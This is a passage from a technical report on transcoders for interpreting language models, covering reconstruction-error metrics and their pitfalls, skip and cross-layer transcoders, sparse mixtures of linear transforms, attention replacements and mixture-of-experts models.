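| Mean squared error (MSE) | mean of ‖y − ŷ‖² | 0 |
| Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) | mean of ‖y − ŷ‖² / mean of ‖y − ȳ‖² | 0 |
| Explained variance | 1 − FVU | 1 |
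| Cosine similarity | mean of (y · ŷ) / (‖y‖ ‖ŷ‖) | 1 |

A network that always outputs the mean MLP output, ȳ, has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 1. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) initialize the decoder to zero and the output bias to ȳ, so their transcoders start training with an FVU of 1 rather than a higher value.

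The small transcoder from the start of this report shows how far the scores can differ. Its output was (0.5, 3) and the target was (0.4, 2.8). Suppose the mean MLP output is (0, 2.5). On this one token:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.1² + 0.2² | 0.05 |
| Error relative to the target's squared length | 0.05 / 8 | 0.6% |
| Error relative to the squared deviation from the mean | 0.05 / 0.25 | 20% |
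| Cosine similarity | 8.6 / (2.83 × 3.04) | 0.9997 |

Most of this target is its mean, which a transcoder can store in its output bias without using any features. A transcoder that outputs only the mean has an FVU of 1, so it explains none of the variance, but its cosine similarity with the target can still be high.

Multiplying y and ŷ by 10 multiplies the MSE by 100 and leaves the other scores unchanged. MSE is therefore unsuitable for comparing layers or models whose activations have different scales. The reported MSE can also differ for the same activations, because some code sums the squared errors over the dimensions and some averages them. In Gemma 3 4B, the sum is 2,560 times the average.

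Scaling down the transcoder's output doesn't change its cosine similarity with the target. Halving the output in the example above leaves the similarity at 0.9997 but raises the squared error from 0.05 to 1.71. Cosine similarity therefore can't reveal the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. When the output has the best length for its direction, the squared error on a token is a fraction 1 − cos² of the target's squared length, so a similarity of 0.95 still leaves an error of about 10 per cent.

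Rescaling each dimension by a different amount changes all four scores. Suppose two output dimensions each have a variance of 1, and their mean squared errors are 0.1 and 0.5. The FVU is 0.6 / 2, or 30 per cent. Normalisation gains of 10 and 1 change the FVU to 10.5 / 101, or about 10 per cent, because the well-reconstructed dimension now accounts for nearly all the variance. This is one reason an FVU for Gemma 3's MLP output before the second normalisation does not apply to the output after it.

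A transcoder's error is informative only alongside its L0, because none of these scores measures sparsity and a low error is easy to reach without it. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a dense network to imitate the MLP sublayer in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, using the same architecture and number of neurons as the original. Its FVU was 0.023, compared with 0.106 for the most accurate transcoder they list at layer 22, but the dense copy is no easier to interpret than the original sublayer.

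### When one token decides the score

FVU divides the total squared error by the total squared deviation from the mean, so one token with an extreme output can outweigh all the others. Suppose the mean is fixed and there are 1,000 tokens. For 999 of them, the MLP output has a squared deviation of 100 and the transcoder's squared error is 20. The other is a first token, with a squared deviation of 1,000,000 and a squared error of 1,000.

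| | Total squared error | Total squared deviation | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 tokens | 19,980 + 1,000 = 20,980 | 99,900 + 1,000,000 = 1,099,900 | 1.9% |
| Without the first token | 19,980 | 99,900 | 20% |

The first token accounts for 91 per cent of the variance, and the transcoder reconstructs it to within 0.1 per cent. The overall FVU is therefore only 1.9 per cent, although it is 20 per cent on the other 999 tokens. The first token can also raise the score. If its squared error were 500,000, the overall FVU would be 47 per cent, even with the same error on the other tokens.

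Delisle and Tan measured this effect in SAEs on the residual stream. There, a single direction can hold most of the variance, and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

FVU of everything else / total FVU ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96 per cent of the variance overall, but leave 33.0 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. That is about 890 times the overall unexplained fraction. The same formula, 1 / (1 − w), roughly fits the example above if w is the first token's share. With w = 0.909 it gives a factor of 11, and the FVU rose by a factor of 10.5.

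For transcoders, the danger is greatest in the few layers whose MLP sublayers write or cancel massive activations.

### When copying the input earns a good score

Choosing the wrong target can make the error look small even when there are no outliers. In the earlier example of a residual-stream target, the stream was ten times as long as the vector the MLP sublayer added, so a network that only copied its input had a relative error of about 1 per cent. Copying the input is equivalent to predicting a vector of zeros for the MLP's output, so the same network's relative error is 100 per cent when measured against that output.

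Paulo and colleagues describe a conversion that makes the point exact. Adding the identity matrix to the linear path of a skip transcoder turns it into a transcoder for the residual stream. The target and the output both gain the same vector x, so the error does not change:

(x + y) − (x + ŷ) = y − ŷ

Measuring the same error against the residual stream instead of the MLP's output increases only the denominator of the relative error. With the same ratio of lengths, a relative error of 20 per cent on the MLP's output becomes 0.2 per cent on the stream. A very low error for a residual-stream target should therefore be compared with the score from simply copying the input.

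### Why published errors are hard to compare

Even with the right target, the result depends on how researchers average. FVU is a ratio of averages, whereas some scripts may compute a ratio for each token and average those. In the outlier example this gives 20.0 per cent, because the first token is only one of a thousand. But tokens whose output lies close to the mean can then inflate the average. A token with a squared deviation of 0.1 and a squared error of 2 has a ratio of 20, and one such token in a hundred adds 20 percentage points to the average.

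Reconstruction scores also depend on centring and squaring. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) evaluates transcoders and sparse replacements for attention sublayers with two scores. The first, explained variance, is above 0.6 in every module. The second divides the mean length of the error by the mean length of the target, without squaring or subtracting the mean, and is below 0.3 in every module. An explained variance of 0.6 leaves 0.4 unexplained, while an error ratio of 0.3 is 0.09 when squared. If a module sat at both limits and its error and target lengths were the same for every token, the mean target would account for about 78 per cent of the target's squared length.

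The FVU depends on sequence length if it includes the first position. Suppose every sequence begins with the extreme token from the example. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the FVU is 1.9 per cent. With sequences of 128 tokens, that token appears eight times as often and the FVU of the same transcoder falls to 0.35 per cent, although its error on ordinary tokens is 20 per cent in both cases.

Teams also use different evaluation text. FineWeb and OpenWebText are public collections of web pages, and SmolLM2 is a small open model with a public training corpus. A dash marks an unspecified detail.

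| Evaluation | Text | Amount | Positions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Text like Gemma 3's training data | 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens | Padding, start and end tokens |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski, across models | FineWeb | 200 batches | First two |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski, layer 22 | Held-out SmolLM2 text | 1 million tokens | – |
| Paulo and colleagues | OpenWebText | 500,000 tokens | – |

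A transcoder usually scores better on text that resembles its training data. McDougall and colleagues evaluate on such text, while Paulo and colleagues trained on two other corpora, the Pile and RedPajama. This difference in training data would explain part of any gap between their scores.

A single FVU for a whole model also depends on how the layers are combined. Suppose an early layer has a variance of 1 and an error of 0.4, and a late layer has a variance of 100 and an error of 10. Their FVUs are 40 and 10 per cent, which average to 25 per cent. Pooling the errors and variances first gives 10.4 / 101, or about 10 per cent, because the late layer contributes nearly all of both. Such differences in scale are realistic. In Qwen 3, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the activation a neuron needs to rank among the strongest grows about tenfold from early to late layers, which would correspond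 to a hundredfold growth in squared size.

Draye and colleagues report an explained variance of about 0.7 to 0.8 for their cross-layer transcoders, a range that covers both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. A reader who trains a transcoder on one layer of Llama and gets 0.75 can't tell from that range whether the result is good for that layer and L0.

### How the error varies with L0, width and layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski give FVU values for several transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, all on the same million tokens:

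| Transcoder | L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Their TopK transcoder | 32 | 0.195 |
| Their TopK transcoder | 64 | 0.166 |
| Gemma Scope 2, sparser version | 47 | 0.156 |
| Gemma Scope 2, denser version | 154 | 0.106 |

Allowing more active features improves reconstruction, but the gains shrink quickly. The TopK transcoder explains 80.5 per cent of the variance with 32 active features, and allowing 32 more adds only 2.9 percentage points. Of the two Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, the one with 107 more active features explains 5 points more. Someone using it to trace a circuit has more than three times as many features to read at each token, for an error about a third lower.

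The FVUs in the table can be compared safely only within each pair of transcoders. The sparser Google transcoder has fewer active features and a lower FVU than the TopK transcoder with k = 64, but this doesn't show that Google's transcoders are better. As Shabalin and Piotrowski note, the two groups have different targets, and Google's transcoders predict the output after Gemma's second normalisation. This difference could favour either group. The evaluation text favours the TopK transcoders, which were trained on the same corpus.

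The same measurements show how small the differences between training methods can be. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried three ways of bringing features closer to the MLP's own neurons, all with 32 active features:

- Starting the encoder at the neurons' input directions gave an FVU of 0.209.
- Adding a loss that pulls each feature towards a combination of a few neurons gave 0.213.
- Letting a feature fire only when its assigned neuron is among the most active gave 0.221.

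The largest increase over the ordinary transcoder is 0.026, slightly less than the 0.029 gained by doubling L0. Comparing two methods at unequal L0 could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order. L0 also counts only active features, so it leaves out any dense path, such as the linear map in a skip connection. McDougall and colleagues found that adding a skip connection lowers a transcoder's FVU at a given L0.

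McDougall and colleagues found, as they expected, that wider SAEs and higher L0 both gave lower reconstruction error on the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B. FVU was roughly comparable for SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Because these results are for SAEs, they don't establish how much width and L0 affect the error of transcoders.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained dense networks to imitate layer 17, each on about 330 million tokens. The FVU was 0.023 with 10,240 neurons, the same number as the original, and 0.152 with 1,280 neurons. The sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoder has almost the same FVU as the smaller network, 0.156, even though its 262,144 features give it about 1.3 billion weights and the network has only about 10 million. The comparison is approximate because the layers and probably the targets differ, but it suggests that the limit on active features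 reduces accuracy far more than any lack of parameters does. The transcoder uses about 47 features on each token, while the dense network can use all 1,280 neurons.

Per-layer results are less common. In the chess model, explained variance stays above 0.6 in every layer, and the attention replacements do worst in the middle layers. A similar plot for a language model could be misleading if the evaluation includes tokens with massive activations. FVU could drop sharply at exactly the layers that write or cancel those activations, making their MLP sublayers seem the easiest to imitate.

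### What the leftover error contains

The error at a token is itself a vector:

ε(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x)

For the small transcoder, the error vector is (−0.1, −0.2). Circuit graphs often include this vector as a separate node so that contributions to later features add up exactly. In the earlier example, the later feature with encoder vector (1, 0.5) receives −0.2 from the error node, which makes up the difference between the transcoder's contribution and the MLP's. But the error node has no encoder vector and no consistent meaning, so everything that passes through it remains unexplained.

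Paulo and colleagues call the error "dark matter", a term from Engels and colleagues' work on SAEs, and say it contains features the sparse network has not captured. The error could instead be noise, in the sense that it follows no pattern that another network could learn or a person could understand. It can't be strictly random, because the MLP sublayer and the transcoder always give the same output for the same input.

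The dense network trained to imitate layer 17 left only 2.3 per cent of the variance unexplained, while the transcoders at layer 22 leave between 11 and 20 per cent. Unless the two layers are very different, most of what the transcoders miss seems to be learnable from the input. Some of it is linear, since skip connections lower the error at the same L0.

Part of the error may be ordinary features that the transcoder had no room for. McDougall and colleagues point out that wider SAEs capture some features that narrower ones miss, so the narrower SAE's error must contain them. Delisle and Tan tested a related effect by letting the dominant direction bypass the SAE, which frees the features that would otherwise reconstruct it. The error in the rest of the activation fell by 33.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models they tested, so a shortage of active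 features of this kind can't explain most of the error in those models.

Another part of the error may be too spread out for any sparse network to represent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron activations in a gated MLP sublayer cluster around zero, with a few very large values. Suppose 50 neurons each write a vector of length 2 and 10,000 others each write one of length 0.1, all in unrelated directions. The strong neurons contribute about 200 to the output's squared length and the weak ones about 100. A transcoder with 50 active features could reproduce the strong neurons' contribution perfectly and still miss a third of the squared length. The missing part would be determined by the input, but describing it would take thousands of small terms.

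Delisle and Tan cite earlier arguments that some structure in language models cannot be decomposed into sparse linear features. Their own SAEs, with 64 active features, did better than 64 principal components but still left 12 to 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. McDougall and colleagues list as open problems how much SAEs miss, how much this affects their use, and whether the missed part, called "dark matter", includes truly nonlinear features. Most of the direct evidence comes from SAEs, and a transcoder's error may differ because it also includes computation that the transcoder failed to imitate.

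To investigate a transcoder's error, a researcher can fit a linear map from x to ε on some text and measure how much of ε it predicts on other text. The researcher can also train a second transcoder from a different random initialization and compare the two errors token by token. If the errors point in similar directions, both transcoders are missing the same thing. Sorting tokens by relative error and reading the worst cases can show whether the failures share a subject, a language or a position in the text.

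## Skip connections, cross-layer decoders, attention and mixture-of-experts models

In a standard transcoder, each feature writes one fixed vector to the output of one MLP sublayer. This limits how much of the sublayer a few active features can reproduce. Researchers have relaxed this limit by adding a linear path, by letting a feature write to several layers, and by replacing the fixed vector with a small matrix. Each of these additions contributes computation that L0 doesn't count, so a lower error at the same L0 doesn't always help someone interpret the features. For attention sublayers and mixture-of-experts models, researchers must first decide what a transcoder should imitate.

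### A linear path beside the features

A skip transcoder adds one matrix, W_skip, that connects the input directly to the output:

TC(x) = W_dec z + W_skip x + b_dec

Paulo and colleagues proposed the skip connection because a sparse network is limited in how it can respond to changes in its input. Close to any input, a ReLU MLP sublayer behaves like a single matrix, usually of high rank, so small changes in the input can move the output in many independent directions. A transcoder with k active features also behaves like a matrix there, but its rank is at most k. In Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, 32 active features let the output move in at most 32 independent directions. W_skip can have a rank of up to 768, but it is the same matrix at every token, so it can supply only a linear response that all inputs share.

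In the small transcoder from the start of this report, the output was (0.5, 3) and the target was (0.4, 2.8). Suppose W_skip multiplies the first input dimension by −0.05 and the second by −0.2. For the input (2, 1), the skip connection adds (−0.1, −0.2) to the output, which removes the error without activating another feature.

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens for each. They report explained variance, which converts to these FVUs:

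| Layer of Pythia-160M | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder | Share of the plain transcoder's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.1% | about 80% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 14.7% | 24% |
| 4 | 25.7% | 12.6% | 51% |
| 6 | 22.2% | 13.5% | 39% |
| 8 | 14.8% | 9.7% | 34% |
| 10 | 15.6% | 11.2% | 28% |

The average FVU over the six layers falls from 16.4 to 10.3 per cent. The matrix needs little storage, since it has about 590,000 parameters, compared with about 50 million in the encoder and decoder of a transcoder with 32,768 features.

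For larger models, Paulo and colleagues compared skip transcoders only with SAEs. In Llama 3.2 1B, the skip transcoders explained 1 to 21 percentage points more variance than the SAEs in all eight layers tested. In four layers of Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoders explained 67 to 82 per cent and the SAEs only 17 to 22 per cent. The skip connection probably doesn't explain most of that gap, because in Pythia-160M the SAEs matched or beat the plain transcoders in every layer. The SAEs' very low scores in Gemma suggest that something went wrong with those SAEs or their evaluation.

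The skip path makes the transcoder harder to interpret because it is active on every token and reads every dimension of the input. The training objective also encourages heavy use of the skip path, which lowers the error without using any of the k active features. Adding the path doesn't lower the features' automated interpretability scores, but those scores don't measure how interpretable the skip matrix is.

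A researcher can still trace contributions through the skip path because it is linear. An earlier feature i contributes this much to a later feature j by way of W_skip:

z_i × (e_j · W_skip d_i)

In the small example, the later feature with encoder vector (1, 0.5) receives −0.2 through the skip path. This amount previously came from the error node and couldn't be traced further. Now the researcher can trace it to whatever wrote the vector (2, 1) into the residual stream, but can't tell from the matrix what the MLP sublayer detected or why it responded. If ten layers with skip paths lie between two features, the contribution can take 1,024 routes, because at each layer it can either pass through the matrix or stay in the residual stream. The total is easy to calculate, but no single route accounts for much of it.

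Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of W_skip to future work, but suggest breaking it into its main input and output directions and comparing it with the best linear approximation of the MLP sublayer. A simpler measurement would be to switch off all the features and compute the FVU of W_skip x + b_dec. If the skip path alone explained half the variance, a low FVU for the full transcoder would be less impressive.

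### Features that write to several layers

Graphs built from single-layer transcoders tend to be repetitive. Similar features appear in many layers, so one concept can occupy a chain of nodes, and a graph for a short prompt can grow to hundreds of nodes. Anthropic introduced the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in 2025 to shorten these chains. A CLT has one encoder per layer, but each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. Draye and colleagues give the equations, in which x_ℓ is the input to the MLP sublayer of layer ℓ:

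z_ℓ = σ(W_enc^ℓ x_ℓ + b_enc^ℓ)

ŷ_m = Σ_{ℓ ≤ m} W_dec^{ℓ→m} z_ℓ + b_dec^m

The prediction for layer m, ŷ_m, is the sum of contributions from the features of layer m and all earlier layers. All the layers therefore have to be trained together to minimize the sum of their reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty.

Suppose three consecutive MLP sublayers each add the vector (0, 1) to the residual stream whenever the text is in French. Three single-layer transcoders would each need a French feature. A CLT can use one feature in the earliest of the three layers, with the decoder vector (0, 1) for each layer, which reduces the number of active features from three to one.

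The formula for connections changes accordingly. The direct contribution of feature i in layer ℓ to feature j in layer m is now a sum over all the outputs that feature i has written to before layer m:

z_i × Σ_{s=ℓ}^{m−1} (d_i^{ℓ→s} · e_j)

If feature i is the French feature and fires at strength 1, it contributes 3 to a later feature with encoder vector (0, 1). The graph shows this as one connection instead of three.

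The shorter graph is accurate only if all three sublayers respond to the same thing. If the third sublayer instead responds to the second one's output, the CLT would still predict the third sublayer's output from the first layer's feature, and the graph would omit a step that the model performs. This omission is the basis for the criticism that CLTs learn unfaithful circuits.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a model with L layers has L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders. GPT2-small has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, so with 24,576 features per layer, each encoder or decoder matrix has about 18.9 million entries. The 12 encoders have about 226 million parameters in total, and the 78 decoders have about 1.47 billion. Twelve single-layer transcoders of the same width have about 226 million parameters in their encoders and the same number in their decoders. The CLT is therefore 3.75 times as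 large as the single-layer set and about 14 times as large as GPT2-small.

In general, a CLT has (L + 3)/4 times as many parameters as a set of single-layer transcoders, so the disadvantage grows with depth. The ratio is 4.75 for a 16-layer model and more than 25 for a 100-layer model. The table compares the GPT2-small example with three CLTs that researchers have trained. Shabalin and Piotrowski analysed the two in the middle rows, which are publicly available.

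| Model | Layers | Features per layer | Encoder parameters | Decoder parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small (example) | 12 | 24,576 | 0.23 billion | 1.47 billion |
| Llama 3.2 1B, public CLT | 16 | 32,768 | 1.1 billion | 9.1 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B, public CLT | 26 | 16,384 | 1.0 billion | 13.2 billion |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues | 16 | 65,536 | 2.1 billion | 18.3 billion |

**Dividing the work.** The Llama CLT in the last row has about 20.4 billion parameters. Training it with Adam in 32-bit numbers takes 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and two running averages, or about 326 GB in total. An Nvidia H100 GPU typically has 80 GB. Data parallelism, the usual way to train on several GPUs, puts a full copy of the network on each one and gives each copy different text. This works for a GPT2-small CLT, which needs about 27 GB, but the Llama CLT is too large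 to fit on one GPU.

Draye and colleagues split the features across the processors instead, an approach they call feature sharding. On eight processors, the work proceeds as follows:

1. Each processor holds 8,192 features per layer, with their encoder vectors and all their decoder vectors. This takes about 41 GB.
2. All eight receive the same batch of activations.
3. Each one computes the activations of its own features and the vectors they write.
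4. The processors add their partial outputs together to get the full prediction for every layer.
5. Each processor computes gradients for its own features and updates them.

For each token, the processors have to add up only 16 output vectors of 2,048 numbers. With data parallelism, they would have to combine gradients for all 20.4 billion parameters at every step. The CLT uses JumpReLU, which suits this arrangement because whether a feature is active depends only on its own pre-activation and threshold. TopK would also require comparing pre-activations across processors to find the highest ones.

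Training on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s (136 GPU-hours), or about 4,900 tokens per second. L0 fell below 100 a third of the way through and continued to fall. This CLT and the one for GPT-2 have the explained variance of 0.7 to 0.8 mentioned earlier, and replacement scores of about 0.8. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* trained its CLTs for GPT2-small on 100 million tokens from FineWeb.

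**Skipping inactive features.** The decoders take up most of the computation, because an ordinary matrix multiplication processes every feature, even those with an activation of zero. Draye and colleagues' fused kernel looks up only the active features. With 65,536 features, 100 of them active, it does about one multiplication for every 655 in the ordinary method. The two methods still take about equally long at these sizes, because graphics processors are far more efficient at large, regular multiplications than at scattered lookups. With half as many features, the lookup is faster only when fewer than about 50 are active, and with a quarter as many, only when fewer than about 20 are. The program therefore starts with ordinary multiplication and switches to lookups when L0 has fallen far enough.

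The two public cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) read the residual stream before normalisation and predict the MLP output, so their features have to approximate the normalisation as well as the MLP.

The CLTs use their extra decoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the share of each feature's total squared decoder length that goes to later layers. For features that don't resemble a neuron, the share was generally above 0.8. For comparison, a feature that wrote equally to its own layer and every later one would have a share of 0.94 if it were in the first of 16 layers, and 0.75 if only three layers came after its own. In late layers, features that resemble neurons formed a separate group with a share of about 0.5.

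### Replacing the write vector with a small matrix

A transcoder feature adds the same vector every time it fires, with only the strength changing. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, argues that this makes transcoders break a computation into too many pieces. For example, Anthropic's earlier transcoders represented addition as a lookup table, with separate features for particular sums, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers in a geometric structure, where one simple transformation could handle many sums. A transcoder with a feature for each specific case would have to be enormous to cover everything an MLP sublayer does.

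Their alternative, which they call a MOLT, is a sum of small linear maps that are rarely active:

MOLT(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

For each transform t, the encoder vector e_t, the threshold b_t and the nonlinear function φ determine whether the transform is active and how strongly. An active transform multiplies the input by the matrix U_t V_t, which has rank at most r because V_t reduces the input to r numbers and U_t expands them back to the full dimension. Training uses the ordinary transcoder target with a sparsity penalty. The penalty multiplies each activation by the overall size of the transform's matrix, much as a tanh or L1 penalty can multiply it by the length of a decoder vector.

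A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Feature 1 of the small transcoder has the encoder vector (1, 0), the bias −1 and the decoder vector (0, 3). Let a transform have the same encoder vector and the threshold 1, and a matrix that turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.5 x₂, 1.5 x₁):

| Input | Activation of both | Feature 1 writes | The transform writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | (0, 3) | (0.5, 3) |
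| (2, 2) | 1 | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (2, 6) | 1 | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |

The transform's output depends on the second input dimension even though its activation doesn't. A transcoder would need more features to do this.

When r = 1, a transform outputs φ(e_t · x − b_t)(v_t · x) u_t. Apart from the threshold, this has the same form as a neuron in a gated MLP sublayer, so a MOLT can directly reproduce the product that such a neuron computes.

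Lindsey and colleagues got the best results by mixing ranks. For every transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. Each group of 31 transforms has about as many parameters as 2,580 transcoder features.

Lindsey and colleagues then trained MOLTs and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. The largest transcoders had about 10 million features and used 1,024 times as much training compute as the smallest runs. The smallest MOLTs still had lower error than these transcoders at the same L0. The transcoders' error also seemed to level off as compute increased, although the researchers say poor tuning may have caused this.

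This is a very large gain, but matching L0 favours the MOLT because L0 counts each active transform as one unit, even if it has rank 512. Twenty active features can span at most 20 output directions, whereas twenty active transforms of average rank have a combined rank of about 1,650. The real figure is probably higher because the high-rank transforms are active more often. A fairer comparison might match the total rank of the active transforms with the number of active features. The comparison at equal parameter counts does show that MOLTs use their parameters more efficiently. In a separate test on another model, MOLTs' response to small input changes was also closer to the MLP's.

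The text that activates a transform shows when it is used, and Lindsey and colleagues found these conditions about as interpretable as those of transcoder features. One high-rank transform activates on full stops and another on Spanish text. A transform's effect is harder to interpret than a transcoder feature's, because a transform has no fixed write direction. A circuit graph therefore needs features from another method, such as SAEs on the residual stream, as its nodes, and the transforms label the connections between them.

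Lindsey and colleagues first tried to interpret a transform by listing the pairs of SAE features it connects most strongly in the weights. This didn't work well, probably because many pairs have large weights but no real role in the model. Graphs for specific prompts were more informative, though some transforms remained unclear. Many connections ran through transforms for common words such as "is". In one graph, a "France" feature fed a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which added nothing to the explanation.

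Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) developed a similar design, the Mixture of Decoders, at about the same time in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. Every transform has full rank, but the transforms share most of their parameters. In the notation above, each column of U_t is the entry-by-entry product of a vector shared by all transforms and a vector specific to transform t. Each extra transform therefore needs only a few new vectors, so a layer can have tens of thousands of transforms. In language models with up to 3 billion parameters, Oldfield and colleagues found a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than with transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know which of the two designs is better, but they suspect that a low rank encourages transforms with narrower and clearer roles.

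### Attention needs a different target

An attention sublayer uses earlier tokens, which a transcoder that reads one position at a time cannot see. For one attention head, the output at position t is

output_t = Σ_s A(t, s) W_OV x_s

where A(t, s) is the weight that position t gives to position s.

Heads are also harder to study one at a time than neurons. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: heads have high rank, combine two circuits and operate across the whole context. The OV circuit determines what information the head moves, and the query-key (QK) circuit determines which positions it attends to. *HeadVis* also found that a head's behaviour on general text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. For example, a head that seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions used the same mechanism on a much wider range of text.

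The tracing method of Dunefsky and colleagues treats the attention weights A(t, s) as fixed, which makes a head's output a linear function of the vectors at the positions it can attend to. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* takes the same approach in GPT2-small, using transcoders for the MLP sublayers and SAEs elsewhere. The graph through the OV circuits and the MLPs is then strictly linear, so its connections need no further approximation.

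**Query and key features.** Each attention head computes a query vector q_t at the current position t and a key vector k_s at each position s it can attend to. The attention score is their dot product divided by the square root of the head's dimension (√64 = 8 in GPT2-small). A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much the head attends to each position. Since q_t depends only on position t and k_s only on position s, separate sparse networks can learn to produce them.

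In a forum post, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, describes replacing every attention and MLP sublayer of GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder. One imitates the MLP sublayers, one the value circuit, which supplies the information that heads move, and one the query-key circuit. The query-key transcoder consists of two networks that read the normalised residual stream. For head h, they predict

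q̂_{t,h} = b^Q_h + Σ_i a^Q_{t,i} u^Q_{i,h}

k̂_{s,h} = b^K_h + Σ_j a^K_{s,j} u^K_{j,h}

Here a^Q_{t,i} is the activation of query feature i at position t, and u^Q_{i,h} is the vector it writes to the query of head h. The key features work in the same way. Multiplying out the dot product shows how a pair of features affects the score:

contribution of i and j = a^Q_{t,i} × a^K_{s,j} × (u^Q_{i,h} · u^K_{j,h}) / 8

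For example, if a query feature fires at strength 2, a key feature fires at strength 3 and their write vectors have a dot product of 4, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 4 / √64 = 3 to the score in a 64-dimensional head. As with connections between MLP features, the dot product depends only on the weights. Each feature affects the score only through its products with the other side's features and bias. According to nuppal, about 10 to 20 features are active per token, with later layers needing more. If both the query and key sides are in that range, the score for each head and each pair of positions is a sum of 100 to 400 feature pairs plus the bias terms.

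The networks are trained to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the queries and keys themselves. *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* explains that much of the variation in attention scores occurs among low scores, which the softmax turns into weights near zero. Suppose a head gives three positions scores of 3, 2 and −10, which correspond to weights of 0.73, 0.27 and almost 0. Predicting −12 instead of −10 gives a squared error of 4 but changes the weights by only about a millionth, whereas predicting 2 instead of 3 gives a squared error of 1 but lowers the largest weight to 0.5. A network trained to minimise the squared error of queries and keys would therefore use features to represent differences that hardly affect the model.

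Even if training on the attention pattern reproduces it perfectly, the predicted queries and keys can differ from the model's own, because the scores don't change when both networks rotate their vectors for a head in the same way. Comparing the predicted vectors with the model's would require an extra loss term that fixes the rotation.

**Sparse attention heads.** A replacement can also imitate the whole attention sublayer. Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) uses many more heads than the original sublayer, but each head reads one direction v_i and writes one direction w_i, and only a few are active at each token. A head's activation is

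z_i(t) = Σ_s A_i(t, s) (v_i · x_s)

and the output is the sum of z_i(t) w_i over the active heads. Each head thus has an activation and a write vector, like a transcoder feature, except that its activation comes from several positions. The separate terms in the sum show how much each position contributed.

OpenMOSS combines Lorsa with MLP transcoders in what it calls a Complete Replacement Model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, can generate graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs have separate nodes for Lorsa heads and MLP features. For each Lorsa node, the site also lists the query features, key features and query-key feature pairs that contributed most to its attention score. A user can therefore look up what a head moved and why it attended to a particular token.

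Even a good explanation of every attention score may not show which head carried a signal from one MLP feature to another. A feature in layer 2 can affect one in layer 9 through a single head in any layer between them, or through several heads in sequence. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, explains attention scores through pairs of query-side and key-side features and also tracks how much each head contributes to each connection between features. It concludes that transcoders, including CLTs, are not enough by themselves for this tracking.

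### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each MLP sublayer is divided into many small MLPs, called experts. A small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token, and some models add a shared expert that processes every token. Leaving out small variations between models, the sublayer computes

MoE(x) = MLP_shared(x) + Σ_{e chosen} r_e(x) MLP_e(x)

where r_e(x) is the weight the router gives to expert e. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that most open frontier models now use this design, while the 13 public transcoders they evaluated are all for dense models, which have a single MLP in each layer.

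A transcoder can imitate a whole mixture-of-experts block or a single expert. For the whole block, the input is the normalised vector that goes to the router and the experts, and the target is the weighted sum of the expert outputs. The transcoder then also has to learn how the router selects experts. This selection makes the target change abruptly, since a tiny change in the input can replace one expert with another.

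A transcoder for a single expert is trained only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, an average expert receives one token in 32, so a billion tokens of text yield about 31 million training pairs. Covering the whole layer would require 256 transcoders. The researcher also has to decide whether the target includes the router weight r_e(x). If it does, the target also depends on the other experts' router scores, because the weights are usually normalised across experts.

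**Capturing the activations.** A hook on the whole block works as it does for an ordinary MLP module, with two extra precautions:

- Some implementations return the router's scores along with the output, so the hook has to select the right part.

- For a single expert, the hook also has to record which tokens the router sent there, because the expert receives them as a shorter list. Fast implementations often process all experts in one fused kernel, which leaves no separate expert output to read.

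Running the block again on the captured input is still a good check, but a few tokens may show large differences. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a small rounding difference can change which one the router picks.

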